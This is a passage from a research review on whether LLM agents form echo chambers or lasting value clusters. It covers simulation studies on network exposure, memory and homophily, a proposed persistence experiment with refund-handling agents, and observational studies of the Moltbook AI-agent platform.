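The scale-free result held up well, but global disagreement no longer fell in the small-world network, and the random network went from having the largest rise in variance to having the smallest. Sarangi and colleagues got similar discrepancies when they ran the original code, so the differences between networks are probably not reliable.

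They then kept the scale-free network and changed only what agents read. Under similar exposure, agents read neighbours with similar positions, as before. Under opposing exposure they mostly read neighbours with distant positions, and under random exposure position played no part. The starting values follow from the reported changes:

| What agents read | Final variance | Final neighbour correlation |
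|---|---|---|
| (At the start) | 2.13 | −0.20 |
| Similar neighbours | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random neighbours | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing neighbours | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Variance rose by 0.59 with the filter and by 0.30 without it. The difference of 0.29 is the best available estimate of similarity's own effect. In a population of fifty, that corresponds to about five agents moving one step outwards.

Neighbour correlation rose at least as much without the filter, probably because agents in a fixed network come to resemble the neighbours they read, and a filter hides the neighbours who differ most. The three correlations differ by less than the variation between runs that Sarangi and colleagues report for related conditions, so their order means little. Still, they are no evidence that filtering by similarity made neighbours alike.

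Part of the rise in correlation may not be due to influence. Neighbours in the starting network happened to disagree more than random pairs would, so the correlation began at −0.20. Shuffling the positions at random would, on average, have raised it to about zero.

The indices also cannot show how many clusters formed. A variance of 2.72 could come from 34 percent of agents at each end and the rest at 0, or from 57 percent split between the two ends and the rest at −1 and 1. An even spread over the five whole numbers already has a variance of 2.

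### Memory and model change the pattern

Sarangi and colleagues next replaced the direct exchange of opinions with a small social network where agents could post, repost, reply and like. At the end of each period, agents answered a question about their position. Agents had either a full memory, with the short-term and long-term summaries of the original experiment, or a simple one that mainly recorded what they observed. In half the conditions, agents saw a reminder of their last stated position before giving a new one.

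| Model | Memory | Reminder | Final variance | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full | Yes | 2.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full | No | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple | Yes | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simple | No | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Full | Yes | 2.61 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Full | No | 2.49 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | Yes | 2.44 | 0.03 |
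| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | No | 2.30 | 0.03 |

With GPT-4o-mini, simplifying the agents' memory and removing the reminder of their own last statement both weakened the echo-chamber pattern. Agents with full memory changed position by an average of 0.24 per step without the reminder, compared with 0.10 with it. Repeatedly reading its own last statement therefore makes an agent hold its position more firmly, much as the retrieval section suggested for agents that fetch their own old notes.

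Agents on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, also moved apart, but not into groups of like-minded neighbours. With full memory and the reminder, their global disagreement was 2.84, compared with a variance of 2.61, so neighbours differed slightly more than random pairs would.

Memory and model each affected the final variance about as much as the choice between similar and random reading did. If the same holds for refund agents, an operator could increase or reduce the agents' disagreement by changing how they summarize their notes, without changing the search rule.

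### Agents that choose their own contacts

If agents choose like-minded contacts themselves, an operator doesn't need to impose a filter. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) tested four models by having agents join a network one at a time. Each new agent learned one fact about itself, for example that it was liberal. It then saw the same kind of fact about up to 50 members, along with how many connections each had, and chose three of them.

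When the list gave only the number of connections, agents chose the members with the most. When it included personal attributes, they favoured members like themselves, a preference known as homophily. Political orientation had the strongest effect across the models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured homophily with assortativity, which is 0 if links ignore the attribute and 1 if every link joins members of the same group. GPT-4o mini scored close to 1 for almost every attribute. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, with little preference by gender but a strong one by political orientation.

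The prompt probably encouraged this, because the agent had little to base its choice on except one fact about itself and two about everyone else. An agent choosing whose refund notes to read would also know how detailed, recent and useful the notes were.

Even strong homophily would not by itself keep two groups apart. If the groups are equal in size, an assortativity of 0.9 means that 5 percent of links run between them. If agents average what they read, those links are enough to halve the gap between the groups in about seven rounds. The split would last only if agents cut nearly all of those links or discounted what they read through them.

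Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, let agents change both their opinions and their contacts. In each step, one agent read a few posts about COVID-19 vaccines from its contacts or from recommended accounts and wrote a new post. It then tended to drop contacts who disagreed with it and add accounts that agreed. Under the same rules for choosing contacts, agents running on ChatGPT split into opposing clusters, whereas agents running on Gemini moved toward agreement in favour of vaccination, possibly because Gemini favoured one position on vaccines more strongly.

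Gu and colleagues also started simulations from real Twitter networks and compared the results with the real data using modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within groups than chance would produce. The real vaccine network had a modularity of 0.71. After 2,000 steps, the simulated networks whose figures they discuss ranged from 0.69 with ChatGPT to 0.73 with Gemma. The close match is weak evidence that agents form such groups, because the simulations began with real users who were already divided.

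### Keeping opponents apart matters only if the model responds to them

In the experiments above, agents' own choices or changing opinions affected whom they heard. In their debates about whether the rebuilt ship is still the same ship, Cau and colleagues instead fixed the amount of contact between opponents in advance. They placed 100 agents at the two ends of a scale from 0 to 6 and varied a homophily setting, h. At h = 0, agents link only to opponents; at 0.5, they link regardless of opinion; and at 1, they link only to agents with the same starting opinion. The researchers used one network for each of five values of h and ran each simulation for 100 rounds, ten times per model.

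With Llama 3.2 3B and equal groups, the agents drifted toward agreeing with the statement. Most of the shift happened within the first 20 rounds at h = 0 and 0.25, but it was slower and more variable at h = 0.5 and 0.75. At h = 1, several opinions remained at the end. One would expect this pattern if keeping opponents apart preserves disagreement.

With Gemma 3 4B, homophily made almost no difference because the agents rarely changed their minds. About half strongly disagreed and half strongly agreed throughout, even at h = 0, where every debate was between opponents.

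The design may exaggerate how fixed Gemma's agents were. Rejecting an argument moves an agent one step away from its opponent, but an agent already at the end of the scale cannot move any further. Such an agent would produce the same flat line whether it rejected every argument or ignored them all.

Gemma's agents did respond when the prompt told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Groups that started equal in size moved toward agreement with the statement at low h, but stayed split at h = 1. When 30 percent of agents began in favour, their view became dominant at h = 0 and 0.25, but not at higher values. A favourable view that started with 10 percent of agents spread widely only at h = 0.

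Small minorities can have this effect because agents see only their neighbours in the network. A majority agent's neighbours all belong to the minority at h = 0 and to the majority at h = 1, so it sees unanimous opposition in the first case and unanimous support in the second. An agent that responds to the share of its contacts who disagree, like those in the peer-pressure experiment of the previous section, can therefore overestimate or underestimate opposition in the whole population.

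### The same feed can produce agreement or two camps

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the personalities in the population instead of the contact rule. He ran 991 simulations, most with 100 agents for 30 rounds and most on Llama 3.1 8B. Agents discussed topics such as gun control and immigration, followed and unfollowed one another, and privately rated their positions on a scale from −3 to 3.

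Each active agent received up to ten posts, ranked by a score that gave up to one point for closeness between the reader's and the writer's positions and further points for likes and recency. This is top-k retrieval with a preference for similar positions, so a popular or recent post from the other side could still reach the reader.

In the baseline condition, agents had average levels of five personality traits, with some variation. The final variance of positions averaged 1.34. It fell to 0.30 when Bin Tareaf made the agents more agreeable and rose to 2.71 when he made them more neurotic. In one displayed run with highly agreeable agents, 98 agents ended on one side and two on the other. In another, with highly neurotic agents, the split was 51 to 49. Raising any of the other three traits usually reduced the variance.

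Groups with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into like-minded camps. Members of groups with similar personalities tended to agree, so they mostly heard their own view.

That kind of echo chamber partly reflects the sizes of the two sides. In a population split 98 to 2, about 96 percent of randomly chosen pairs are on the same side. A high share of links between like-minded agents is therefore evidence of separation only if both sides are reasonably large. Bin Tareaf notes that this measure has to be read together with the variance.

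A lasting difference between agreeable and neurotic agents could also come from the personality instructions themselves, which return in every prompt.

### Opposing views reduce the spread but do not bring agreement

The most direct remedy is to show agents opposing views. In the reproduction by Sarangi and colleagues, this reduced the variance of the agents' views from 2.13 to 1.80, while the other two kinds of exposure raised it. The agents were still far from agreement, because a variance of 1.80 is close to that of views spread evenly over the whole scale.

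Wang and colleagues tested two milder measures in the scale-free network. With the "active nudge", an agent that expressed an extreme position saw an opposing view from another agent. With the "passive nudge", it saw a general remark such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both nudges reduced the number of extreme positions and the neighbour correlation.

The passive nudge may work for a reason unrelated to the filter. It repeats the same call for moderation to agents at both ends of the opinion range, which pulls both groups toward the middle. Variance can therefore drop even if agents haven't considered the other side's arguments.

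Polarization is harder to reduce when some agents deliberately push others apart. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) gave some agents extreme positions and made them more active and more stubborn. Even a few of these manipulators noticeably increased polarization. Assigning other agents to argue against them reduced the effect, as did changing exposure, connections or activity levels across the network, but generally none of these measures returned polarization to its level without the manipulators. Manipulators that never change their position act like the fixed extremists in the earlier simulations, so a remedy has to stay in place for as long as they are active.

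### None of these clusters has passed the test for a value cluster

A value cluster must concern what to prefer or how to act, and must outlast the conversation that produced it. Opinions on euthanasia and gun control meet the first condition better than opinions on the identity of a ship, because they usually reflect moral priorities. But an agent's number on a scale is only its answer to one question, and does not show whether the agent would weigh suffering against the protection of life in the same way when advising a hospital or sorting requests for help.

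Political labels are even weaker evidence. The agents that chose contacts of the same political orientation had received a label such as "liberal" in the prompt. Their choices show that the label affected whom they followed, but not that they held the corresponding values when doing other work.

Bin Tareaf came closer to checking for a general disposition by giving agents a standard 120-item personality questionnaire before the main simulations. For one model, the scores put nine groups in almost perfect order from least to most agreeable, but the two extremes differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and the instructions hardly affected the agents' behaviour. A values questionnaire could have the same problem: agents' answers could shift in the right direction while their decisions stay the same.

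It is also unclear whether the agents meet the second condition, persistence. In the debates by Cau and colleagues, the software writes each agent's current position into the prompt before every exchange, so deleting that entry would delete the position. The agents of Wang and colleagues have a long-term memory, but that does not show what they would do in a later session on another task.

In the reproduction, removing the reminder meant that the agents no longer saw their last stated position, though they kept their memories. They became less stable and less similar to their neighbours, but some of the pattern remained. This suggests that both the reminder and the memory helped to maintain the pattern. The test does not show whether the memory alone would keep two groups apart after the discussion.

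Wang, Sarangi, Cau and their respective colleagues tested random or no filtering in separate runs. None of the three groups let clusters form under a filter and then removed it from the same population, so their comparisons test whether a filter helps to create clusters, not whether clusters survive without it. The groups also did not open new sessions to compare agents' decisions before and after interaction.

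The runs were also too short to distinguish slow merging from permanent division. If each of two equal groups takes 0.5 percent of the notes it averages from the other group, 74 percent of the gap between them remains after 30 rounds, but only 5 percent after 300.

### An experiment that could test persistence

A direct test could use agents that handle refunds. Fifty agents would run on the same model with identical instructions, so neither could keep their views apart. Their starting differences would come from their saved notes on past cases, which would range evenly from lenient to strict. The experimenters would make exact copies of this population and give each copy a different rule for which agents read each other.

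One copy would read ten notes per round from agents with similar positions, another would read ten random notes, and a third would read only its own notes. The third is needed because agents may become more extreme, or drift to a position the model is biased towards, just by repeatedly writing and rereading their views. Comparing similar and random reading alone cannot separate this effect from influence between agents.

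After 150 rounds, the experimenters would copy the population with similar reading again. One copy would keep the filter for another 150 rounds, while the other would switch to random notes. The combination of outcomes would then indicate what held the groups together:

| Similar reading | Random reading | After the switch to random notes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | One group | The groups merge | The filter kept them apart |
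| Two groups | One group | The groups stay apart | Saved notes or resistance to distant views now keep them apart |
| Two groups | Two groups | The groups stay apart | The starting notes or the agents' own rereading are enough |
| One group | One group | No change | A common pull or contact through the filter is stronger than the separation |

The second row would be the clearest evidence that filtering created value clusters that no longer depend on it. To rule out a slow merger, the experimenters should check that the gap between the groups had stopped shrinking during the last rounds.

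They would measure each agent's values by its choices on the hundred-claim test from the previous section, given before the first round, at the switch and at the end. The agents would not save these decisions, so that the test could not influence later rounds. With a hundred claims, the share that an agent grants has a standard error of up to 0.05 from chance. For the average of 25 agents, the standard error is about 0.01, small enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between two groups.

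Some claims should come from areas the agents never discussed. If they exchanged notes only about missing parcels, the test could include damaged furniture and cancelled concerts. If two groups differ only on parcels, they have different parcel policies, but if one is also more generous about furniture and concerts, the difference looks more like a value. The test should also include a few clear-cut claims to check for a general habit of saying yes, much as Bin Tareaf used a neutral topic to detect agents that answered everything more extremely.

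The first version of the test could select notes by measured position, as in the experiments with explicit filters. A second version should select them by their text, because AI agents are more likely to use an ordinary search. The software by Sarangi and colleagues already has a feed that picks the ten posts most similar to an agent's profile and recent activity, but they used it to study how often agents post and reply, not whether their positions separate.

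One such test would cover only one population, so the experimenters would have to repeat it with different starting notes. With 20 starting populations, the agents would write about a million notes, not counting the test decisions. Yazici and colleagues collected slightly more responses than that.

At the end, the experimenters could swap memories between agents from two groups that had stayed apart. If a strict agent given a lenient agent's memory then decided the hundred claims as leniently as that agent had, the value would be stored in the saved text.

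## Observations of AI agents on social platforms

Researchers have watched agents with many different owners read and answer one another on public sites, but they have not yet run a persistence test like the one proposed above. Most of this work concerns Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents in many of its communities posted in recurring patterns, but there was little sign that they changed one another's positions, and none of the studies measured values directly.

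*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists an older site, Chirper.ai, with about 65,000 agents. According to their comparison, those agents had no memory of their own, so they could hardly have kept a position they picked up there.

### How agents reach Moltbook and what they read there

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Most agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026) that the owner confirms the agent's registration by email and a post on X. An instruction file then tells the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it, which means looking at the feed and perhaps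 commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents on Moltbook came through the feed of new posts, and few through mentions, direct messages or popular posts. Submolts do little to narrow which agents meet. Zerhoudi's group found 63.4 percent of all posts in a single submolt, "general", and among the 863 submolts with at least ten posts, 92.5 percent covered nearly all of the group's 13 topics.

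Moltbook's rule for which posts agents see is closer to reading the latest notes than to reading similar ones. Agents that search by similarity could still split into clusters, even if none formed on Moltbook.

Researchers can download posts, comments, timestamps and vote totals from the site, but they cannot see which posts an agent read without replying, what its owner told it or what it saved in memory. The largest collection of text, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, has 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days up to 9 March.

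*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. By May the site had more than 200,000 agents with verified owners and about 15 million comments. Apart from a small experiment by Wilson's group, the findings below come from its first six weeks.

### A stable average and lasting variety

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents' posts grew more alike. They converted 290,251 posts, dating from the site's launch to 8 February, into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. After the first few days, the daily average embeddings were almost identical. But individual posts remained very different from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the site did not collapse into an echo chamber.

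The stable average alone is little evidence of whether the agents have split into clusters, because each day's average combines thousands of posts whose differences cancel out. Two camps of constant size would also produce a stable average and lasting variety.

A better test for clusters compared each post with the ten most similar posts of the same day. This similarity rose for about three days and then stayed the same. Bounded confidence would draw the members of each cluster closer together, so the similarity should have kept rising until the clusters had formed. The result is evidence against bounded confidence in the topics agents write about. It is weaker evidence about their positions, because embeddings follow topics more closely than stances, as shown in the retrieval section.

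Li and colleagues also tracked individual agents by splitting the history of each one with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half. Most agents changed only modestly between the halves, and the most active changed least. They moved in unrelated directions, with no general shift toward the site's average. The researchers then compared the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post. On average, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on. The changes looked much the same when the researchers used a random post from the same day instead.

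This is the most direct evidence against influence on Moltbook, but it covers only one kind of contact. Agents read many posts without commenting, and an agent that handles refunds could become more lenient after reading a post, even if it never writes about refunds on Moltbook.

### Local habits and weak ties to personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked within submolts instead of across the whole site. Their data cover 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. For each of 189 larger submolts, they grouped the posts by embedding and asked a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. In 130 of these submolts (68.8 percent), at least one group met this test.

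A norm here means a recurring pattern of posts, and some of these patterns were templates. More than half of all posts in the data were nearly identical, machine-readable commands for creating a digital token. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these commands, which made up 96 percent of that day's posts. Agents that copy such a command share a format and perhaps an owner's interest in tokens, but they don't necessarily share a view on how to act.

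Complaints about these commands come closer to expressing values, because they concern what agents ought to post. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the commands in submolts devoted to other subjects, 305 of which were complaints. Some complaints came from submolts that the commands had never reached. But 305 is a small number among a million posts, and agents hardly ever used votes to express disapproval. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments.

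Feng and colleagues also compared what agents wrote with their personas, the short descriptions on their profiles. They paired descriptions with random agents' texts and set a similarity threshold that only 5 percent of these random pairs exceeded. Among real pairs, 5.8 percent of posts and 11 percent of comments exceeded it, so posts matched their authors' personas barely more often than chance. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, below the random-pair median of 0.491.

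Agents' ties to their personas might have weakened in this way if the agents had been moving toward their neighbours' positions, but the same would happen if they ran out of things to say about themselves and turned to whatever the feed offered. Most personas also describe interests or a role, which don't show how strict or lenient an agent would be. Zerhoudi's group found that 62 percent of agents presented themselves as related to AI or technology and 18 percent as helpers or assistants.

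The two groups disagree about whether rewards affect what agents post. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post and moved further from their personas. But agents' posts matched their personas less over time anyway, so posts written after any date would tend to show some drift. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's next posts moved toward its well-rated ones and away from its badly rated ones. They found no more movement than with randomly shuffled ratings.

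### Groups that post together but comment across boundaries

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, drew two networks from the site's first twelve days. One linked agents that had posted in the same submolt, and the other linked commenters to the authors of the posts they commented on. Modularity, the measure of grouping that Gu and colleagues also used, gave different pictures:

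| Network | Modularity | Links between different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Posted in the same submolt | 0.65 | 35.2% |
| Commented on the other's post | 0.30 | 69.6% |

The strong grouping in the first network comes partly from how the network is defined. If five agents post once each in the same submolt, the method links every pair of them, even if none has read the others' posts. A comment is better evidence of contact, and most comments crossed group boundaries. If agents averaged their positions with those of the posts they commented on, this much contact would soon bring the groups together.

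Comments on Moltbook rarely led to an exchange. Price and colleagues found that only 1 percent of comment links ran in both directions. Zerhoudi's group, using longer records, found 3.3 percent. They also found that 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own posts and that in 85.6 percent of threads no comment received a reply. In the DW model, the opinions of a pair of agents move toward each other, but on Moltbook the author of a post may never learn what the commenter thinks.

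Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the comments mostly unrelated to the posts. A program that classifies arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of cases, support in 34.2 percent and conflict in 0.01 percent. They also report that a comment and its post share at most about 3 percent of their combined vocabulary. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short comment may answer a long post well and still have an overlap this low. If a comment has 20 different words, its post has 150 and they share five, the overlap is 5 out of 165, or 3 percent.

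### Little of what agents read stays with them

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the software that assembles an agent's input. For one representative OpenClaw agent, they estimated that instructions, tool descriptions, identity files and other fixed material took up about 25,300 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8 percent of the total.

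A post may have a substantial effect even if it makes up a small share of the prompt, just as a one-line question in a long prompt can determine the whole answer. Whether the agent retains the post matters more for lasting groups. In the version Dube and colleagues examined, the software discarded what an agent had read in the feed unless the agent deliberately wrote it to memory, but it loaded the identity files every time. Dube and colleagues therefore suggest that what looks like learning between agents is often a brief reaction to text in the current context.

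Wilson and colleagues used an April version of the OpenClaw software, which may retain more than earlier versions. They describe a continuing session for each agent, with older content condensed into a summary when the context fills up, so some trace of other agents' posts could survive for days. Posts also remain on the site, where other agents can find and reuse them, so a community's habits could last even if its members remember nothing.

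On Moltbook, the instruction files that every agent fetches had a much clearer effect than other agents' posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of these files and compared activity before and after six changes. When a new rule capped what agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day activity fell by 88 percent. After a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48 percent, although only four days of later data were available. Other events may have contributed, and the cap forced agents to comply. Still, thousands of agents changed their behaviour at the same time without having to persuade one another.

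### How much people wrote or steered

Some of the content on Moltbook came from people. Ning Li describes press and security investigations that found the platform's database was open and that outsiders could post as any agent. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners.

Zerhoudi's group got a very different result. It found 106,916 X accounts, nearly all linked to exactly one agent. The two counts cover different populations, since many registered agents never posted. One person could also have opened several of the X accounts, about 71 percent of which had a default picture and no description.

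Ning Li tried to detect human intervention from the timing of agents' posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person may post at any time. For each agent, he computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.06. He took a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were below 0.5 and 54.8 percent were above 1.

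After Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the whole population. This fits the idea that people were actively using these agents.

But agents can also post irregularly without human help. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). This is 0.89 for an agent that posts on one waking in five, and it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three wakings in four. An outage can also raise the coefficient. For example, nineteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give 1.45. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, often with less than a minute between actions, and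 took this as a sign of automation. The share of agents that people steered is therefore very uncertain.

Even perfect timing data would not show how much people shaped the content, because an owner can write an agent's identity file once and never intervene again. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, varying one part of their configuration at a time. Among agents with the same model but different personality files, average text length ranged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one told to explain. The agent with a contrarian personality used phrases of disagreement about ten times as often per sentence as the terse one. The researchers tested only one agent per personality and measured style rather than values, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

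### Why a cluster does not reveal its cause

Suppose someone discovers two forums of refund agents, one clearly stricter than the other. There are at least three ways this could have happened.

The agents in a cluster may have been alike before they met. If 50 agents accept 30 percent of doubtful claims, 50 accept 70 percent, and nine in ten of each kind join the forum that suits them, the forums will average 34 and 66 percent even though no agent has changed. Moltbook has likely examples. Among its most connected agents, Price's group found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency, and their names suggest that they were set up for that purpose. Wilson's contrarian agent favoured submolts about philosophy and AI, and an observer who saw it only there might think those submolts had made it contrarian.

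The agents may instead follow a shared source. If the owners of the two forums post different guidelines, the forums' members will diverge without reading one another. Many Moltbook agents write about losing their memories, and the standard identity file contains the sentence "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory", so agents could arrive at this theme independently. Such sources can sustain clusters even when every agent listens to every other, as in the simulations with different targets.

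Another possible explanation is that the agents influenced one another, as bounded confidence requires. Even clear evidence of influence would not prove a confidence bound, because ordinary averaging within two separate forums also produces two groups.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Three kinds of data would help: agents' positions before they first read one another, a record of everything each agent reads, and feeds that the site assigns at random. For the two forums, they would point to different causes:

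| Cause | Before contact | Reading records | Randomly assigned feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were already alike | The groups already differ | Changes do not follow what agents read | The original difference remains |
| A shared source | The groups differ little | Changes follow the same file or guideline | The groups still form if the source stays |
| Influence between agents | The groups differ little | Agents move toward posts they have read | Agents move toward the posts assigned to them |

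Before an agent joins a platform, researchers could measure its positions with the hundred-claim test described earlier. The owner should also record the agent's model, instructions and any saved notes. Researchers can see an agent's first post on Moltbook, but by then the agent has usually read the site's instructions and perhaps hundreds of posts.

Records of what agents read have to include posts they did not answer. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether an agent ignored a post because the opinion in it was too far from the agent's own, which would suggest a confidence bound, or never received the post because of a search filter. The records also have to include files from outside the site, because two agents may change their opinions after reading the same news rather than by influencing each other.

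Records alone would not establish whether posts influence agents, because agents partly choose what they read. If an owner tells a strict agent to be more lenient, the agent may also start opening lenient posts. The posts would then appear to have made it more lenient, although the owner's instruction caused both changes. Randomly assigning posts removes this possibility because the posts an agent receives no longer depend on anything about the agent.

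A platform could test directly for a confidence bound. It would measure each agent's position with the claims test, show the agent posts at randomly chosen distances from that position, and repeat the test a week later. If agents moved toward nearby posts but not distant ones, they would have a bound of their own. If distance made no difference, any later split under a similarity search would have to come from the search.

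The platform would have to keep groups apart to test them as wholes. If half the agents on one site received similar posts and the other half received random ones, the two halves would still read each other's posts, so each rule would affect both halves. Separate copies of the site would avoid this, as in the controlled experiments with different exposure rules.

The agents would also have to stay active long enough for clusters to merge or split. In the twelve days that Price and colleagues studied, 46 percent of accounts posted or commented exactly once. Zerhoudi's group found that among agents with at least five recorded actions, more than nine in ten had stopped at least two days before the record ended. An agent that ran every half hour for 40 days would complete 1,920 rounds, enough to observe many of the mergers and splits in the simulations, but very few agents on Moltbook came close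 to that number.
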